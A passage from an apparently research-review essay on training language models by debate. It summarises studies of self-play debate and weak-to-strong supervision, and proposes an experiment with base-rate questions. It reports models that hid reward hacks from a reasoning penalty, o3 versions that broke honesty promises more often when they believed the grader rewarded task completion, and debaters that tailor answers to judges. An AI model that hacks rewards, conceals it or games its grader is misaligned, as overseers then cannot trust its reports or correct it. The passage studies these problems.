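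This arrangement supports a modest version of Shah's claim. When people can state a better standard, they can write it into the judge's instructions or the rules, and training can then reward models for meeting it. But the arrangement also moves people further from individual arguments. Askell imagined a judge who hears about a bias and corrects it, whereas here someone has to notice a pattern across many debates and decide to change the protocol.

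### Better evidence and better labels

Earlier researchers used debate to train models in other ways. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers first taught a small language model, a version of Llama 3, to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. The model then debated itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn, and the researchers continued the debate from both. Training made the model more likely to give the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

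With training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants, which trained without an opponent, also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy when hearing them did not improve.

The debaters' arguments became more informative in at least one way. After self-play, their speeches contained 96% more words quoted from the stories. The consultants quoted less over time, and in the final version's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first speech. The debaters' skills also transferred from the trained judge to an untrained GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned more than how to exploit one judge's peculiarities.

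Debaters can quote more evidence without drawing better conclusions from it. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, a fully trained debater claims that a family are missionaries, and cites as evidence a character's remark that they can have as many babies as they want. The debaters' replies to each other also seem to have mattered little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of cases where it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates. Because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, training gave the model no reason to work out which answer was right.

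*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead used debate to train the supervisor. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, hoping the strong model will outperform it. Here, two copies of the strong model debated whether an answer was correct. Four weak models read the questions, each with a different set of debates, and learned from correct labels to judge the answers. They then labelled new questions, and the strong model learned from the average of their labels.

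On science questions, the strong model reached 92.6% accuracy when its teacher had read debates, 91.5% when its teacher had not, and 93.4% when it learned from correct labels. Debates therefore raised the share of the gap recovered, a measure DeepMind's researchers also used, from 44% to 76%. The gap was only 3.4 points, so this increase came from a gain of 1.1 points in accuracy. On three other sets of questions, accuracy improved by 0.6 or 0.7 points. One of these sets concerned people's preferences between chatbot replies, and accuracy on it stayed at about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

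Most of the improvement depended on using several weak models. With only one, having it read debates improved the strong model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any of the four sets. The debates may have helped because each one brought up different considerations, which the averaging combined. Lang and colleagues trained the strong model on the weak models' estimates of whether each answer was right, and did not train it to debate. So a model can benefit from an improvement in its supervisor, but these estimates contain only the supervisor's conclusions and not its reasons.

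### A way of reasoning or a way of writing

A model may write out a good argument because judges like it and still reach its answer by guessing, as the earlier example of puzzles about rare diseases showed. Competition mathematics makes this difficult because a wrong method rarely produces the right number. Alice's greater accuracy on new problems is therefore decent evidence that the model got better at reasoning about mathematics, though some of its correct answers may have come from flawed solutions. In many other fields, guessing well is easier and bad guesses are harder for the judge to spot.

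*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a result that makes this problem more serious. When the answer checker provided the rewards, the model scored much higher on problems it had trained on than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when a judge provided the rewards, with or without Bob. The baseline showed the same pattern when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They concluded that skill at convincing a judge transfers to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. One explanation they offer is that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If they are right, the ability to satisfy a judge could spread to new subjects faster than the standard of reasoning the judge was supposed to teach.

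Google and OpenAI each did research in 2026 that bears on this problem, but neither tested debate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. Google did not use the run to build any product. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

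If the 26% increase is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of silent ones rose from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

while the number that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, it went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty evidently changed what the model wrote without making it behave better.

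DeepMind's debate experiment avoided this mistake because the judge never saw the debaters' private thinking. But the judge did see Alice's solution, where something similar could happen. A judge who penalises any argument that leaves out the patient's group will teach Alice to mention the group. That may change how Alice thinks about the problem, or only what Alice writes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether models try to please whatever grades them. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to please the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing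 a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. With an earlier version, the copy that thought the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the model's beliefs about its grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend on coding-style choices was similar but varied from task to task.

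If debate training has the same effect, it could produce misleading evidence for Shah's claim. A debater might try to work out what its judge will accept. If developers then teach the judge to use the relevant group's base rate, the debater will soon start answering 81% at the clinic. It gives the new answer because it has learned what the judge now accepts, but it appears to have adopted the better standard, and may have done so faster than a debater that was trying to reason well. Nobody can predict from its debates what it will answer when it doesn't expect a judge.

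Højmark and colleagues also found that beliefs about the grader have more effect on models with more practice at cheating. In an open model that researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the average effect was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. Since debate reduced judge hacking in DeepMind's experiment, it might reduce this effect too. But both debaters spend their whole training trying to win a verdict, which could make them even more sensitive to what a judge favors.

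### The missing test

None of these experiments improved the judge's standard during training and then checked whether the improvement appeared in a model working alone. Researchers could do this with the medical cases. They would start with a model trained by debate under a judge who accepts the general population's base rate, and confirm that it answers 9% for the clinic patient when nobody is judging. They would then make four copies and train each further in a different way, using only medical questions.

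| Continued training | What the judge does | What the copy would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Keeps the old rule | How much changes through practice alone |
| Debate | Follows the new rule, which people have added to its instructions | Whether verdicts can pass on a standard that people supply |
| Debate | Has no fixed rule, and accepts a good explanation | Whether debaters can introduce the standard themselves |
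| No opponent | Follows the new rule, which people have added to its instructions | Whether the opponent makes a difference |

The copy with the open-minded judge would test the part of Shah's claim that depends most on debate, since no person would have told the judge what the better rule was. If the copy without an opponent did just as well as the debaters whose judge had the same instructions, the instructions rather than debate would explain the result.

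After training, each copy would answer new kinds of question with no opponent, no judge and no mention of debate. Suppose a bank's software flags 95% of fraudulent payments and 2% of honest ones. Fraud accounts for 0.1% of all payments, but 5% of large transfers to new accounts. The software flags one of these transfers. A model that uses the rate for all payments would calculate

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

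or a 4.5% chance of fraud. With the rate for transfers of this type, the result is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71

In a 2026 study of debate training by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, gains usually carried over to a subject left out of training, which gives some reason to expect improvements to spread this way.

The questions would have to rule out simpler habits that give the same answer. A model might have learned to choose the narrowest group or the highest rate. Some questions should therefore include a tempting figure the model should reject, such as a fraud rate based on only three earlier payments at the same shop. In others, the general rate should be the right one, as it was for the woman at the routine screening. A few questions shouldn't need a base rate at all.

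To separate reasoning from writing, the researchers would ask for some answers with a full explanation and others as a single number. The model could think privately in both cases, because many models reason badly when they can't work through a problem first. If a copy used the right base rate in its explanations but gave the wrong number when asked only for a number, it would mostly have learned how to present an argument.

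The researchers could then use the method of Højmark and colleagues, training one version of each copy on documents saying that graders prefer the general rate and another on documents saying that graders prefer the rate for the relevant group. A model that had adopted the better standard should give nearly the same answers in both versions. Large differences would mean that it was still tailoring its answers to a judge, even when none was present.

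The test would need many questions and several training runs. With 1,000 questions for each copy and accuracy near 50%, two equally good models could easily differ by about four percentage points through chance. That is twice the difference between debate and the baseline at their peaks in DeepMind's experiment. Training runs also vary, so comparing a single run of each kind could give a misleading result even with unlimited questions. The researchers should also repeat the test after training the models on unrelated work, because a standard that disappears within a few weeks of other training would be of little use.
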